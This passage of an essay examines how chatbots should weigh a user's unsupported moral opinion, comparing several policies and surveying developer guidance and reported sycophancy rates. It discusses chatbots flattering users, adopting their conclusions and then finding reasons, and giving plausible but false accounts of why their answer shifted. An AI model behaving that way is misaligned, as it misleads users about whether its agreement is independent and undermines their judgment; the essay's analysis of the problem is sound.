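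Explaining the shift to the user has two less obvious drawbacks. A chatbot may not know why its answer shifted, so the explanation it gives may be plausible but false. And some users will hear the explanation as a compliment. "Your judgment changed my mind" could make a person surer than plain agreement would, even though the chatbot has just told them that its agreement is not independent.

In response to a user's bare opinion, a chatbot could **lower its confidence but never reverse its verdict**. This suits those who accept moral testimony only as a sign that they may have reasoned badly. It also prevents the most embarrassing result, which is giving opposite verdicts to two users with the same facts. But the chatbot would still answer "permissible" even when the user's judgment was good enough to make "wrong" the more probable answer. This approach also doesn't break the loop, because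 the user may count the chatbot's lower confidence as independent support, as in the third row of the table.

The policy is also lopsided if opinions can lower the chatbot's credence but never raise it. With the user who is right 60% of the time, the chatbot's credence in "permissible" would fall from 0.7 to 0.61 if the user said "wrong" and stay at 0.7 if the user said "fine". Its expected credence would then be about 0.66, which breaks the rule that expected shifts must cancel out. To avoid this, the chatbot could raise its credence when the user agrees, without presenting the increase to the user as further support.

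**The chatbot changes its verdict only for reasons it can state.** Under this policy, it would respond to "I think it would be wrong" by asking why. If the user answers that the parent is calm only in familiar rooms, the chatbot can change its verdict, and the user can see why. This weakens the feedback loop between them, because a reason they can both examine does not become stronger each time one of them repeats it.

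Requiring a chatbot to state the reason it changed its verdict disadvantages people who have noticed something but can't put it into words. A chatbot that questions an exhausted carer about every feeling will also seem more like an examiner than an adviser. And a chatbot that adopts the user's conclusion first and then looks for support will nearly always find a reason to state. Everything it says may be true, as with the truthful flatterer in the simulations. The requirement therefore works only if the stated reason would also have changed the chatbot's verdict for a user who had expressed the opposite opinion.

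For a serious personal decision, the chatbot can sensibly say which view it held before hearing the user's, ask for the user's reasons, and change its verdict if it hears a good one. If it gives weight to the user's opinion even without a good reason, it should briefly say so. In lighter conversations it can skip most of this, since little harm comes from being slightly too sure about which present to buy. Neither Batista and Griffiths nor Ryu and colleagues tested whether such an explanation keeps people from counting their own opinion twice. The informed users in the simulations give some reason to hope it would, but they were perfect reasoners, and they only suspected flattery in general and received no explanation of each answer.

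### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI reorganized its published guidance, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and support for human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Both values seem to favor telling the care-home user that their own opinion was the only reason for a shift in the model's view. A user who mistakes the model's agreement for an independent opinion does not understand the basis for their choice.

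The Spec also warns that a model fails its users if it "optimizes for immediate approval", and that it replaces their judgment with its own if it privately decides what they really want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this passage at length. The model should instead raise information or consequences that the user may have overlooked and help them reflect, without treating its guess about their eventual decision as a decision they have made. This is close to the neutral style in the experiment by Ryu and colleagues. The passage rules out flattery, but it doesn't settle how much weight a bare opinion deserves, because an honest update is not an attempt to win approval.

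Earlier versions of the Spec addressed agreement more directly. In early 2025 OpenAI wanted its models to act like "a firm sounding board" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*) instead of handing out praise. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. Responding to a user who gives a sincere moral opinion without reasons is surely one of those cases.

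In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that relies more on character and judgment than on rules. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter and to be open about its confidence and reasoning. It also asks Claude to approach ethics with the humility people bring to open empirical questions, and to stay uncertain among different moral views instead of committing to one theory. This leaves room for a user's opinion to count as evidence, but doesn't specify how much weight it should get.

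Under the constitution, Claude should give balanced information on hot-button political issues and generally not volunteer its own opinion. If Claude followed this on abortion, it would give no verdict that the user could mistake for independent support, though some users might still take its silence as approval, as they did with the passive style. The care home move is a private decision rather than a political controversy, so a user who asks whether it would be wrong can reasonably expect an answer.

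Models do not always follow such guidance. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). When OpenAI tested compliance with an earlier version, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall, a figure that covers far more than sycophancy. Anthropic's study of personal guidance, as quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, found sycophantic behavior in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality, the highest rate it reported for any subject. Users often have firm convictions about spirituality and no way to check the answer.
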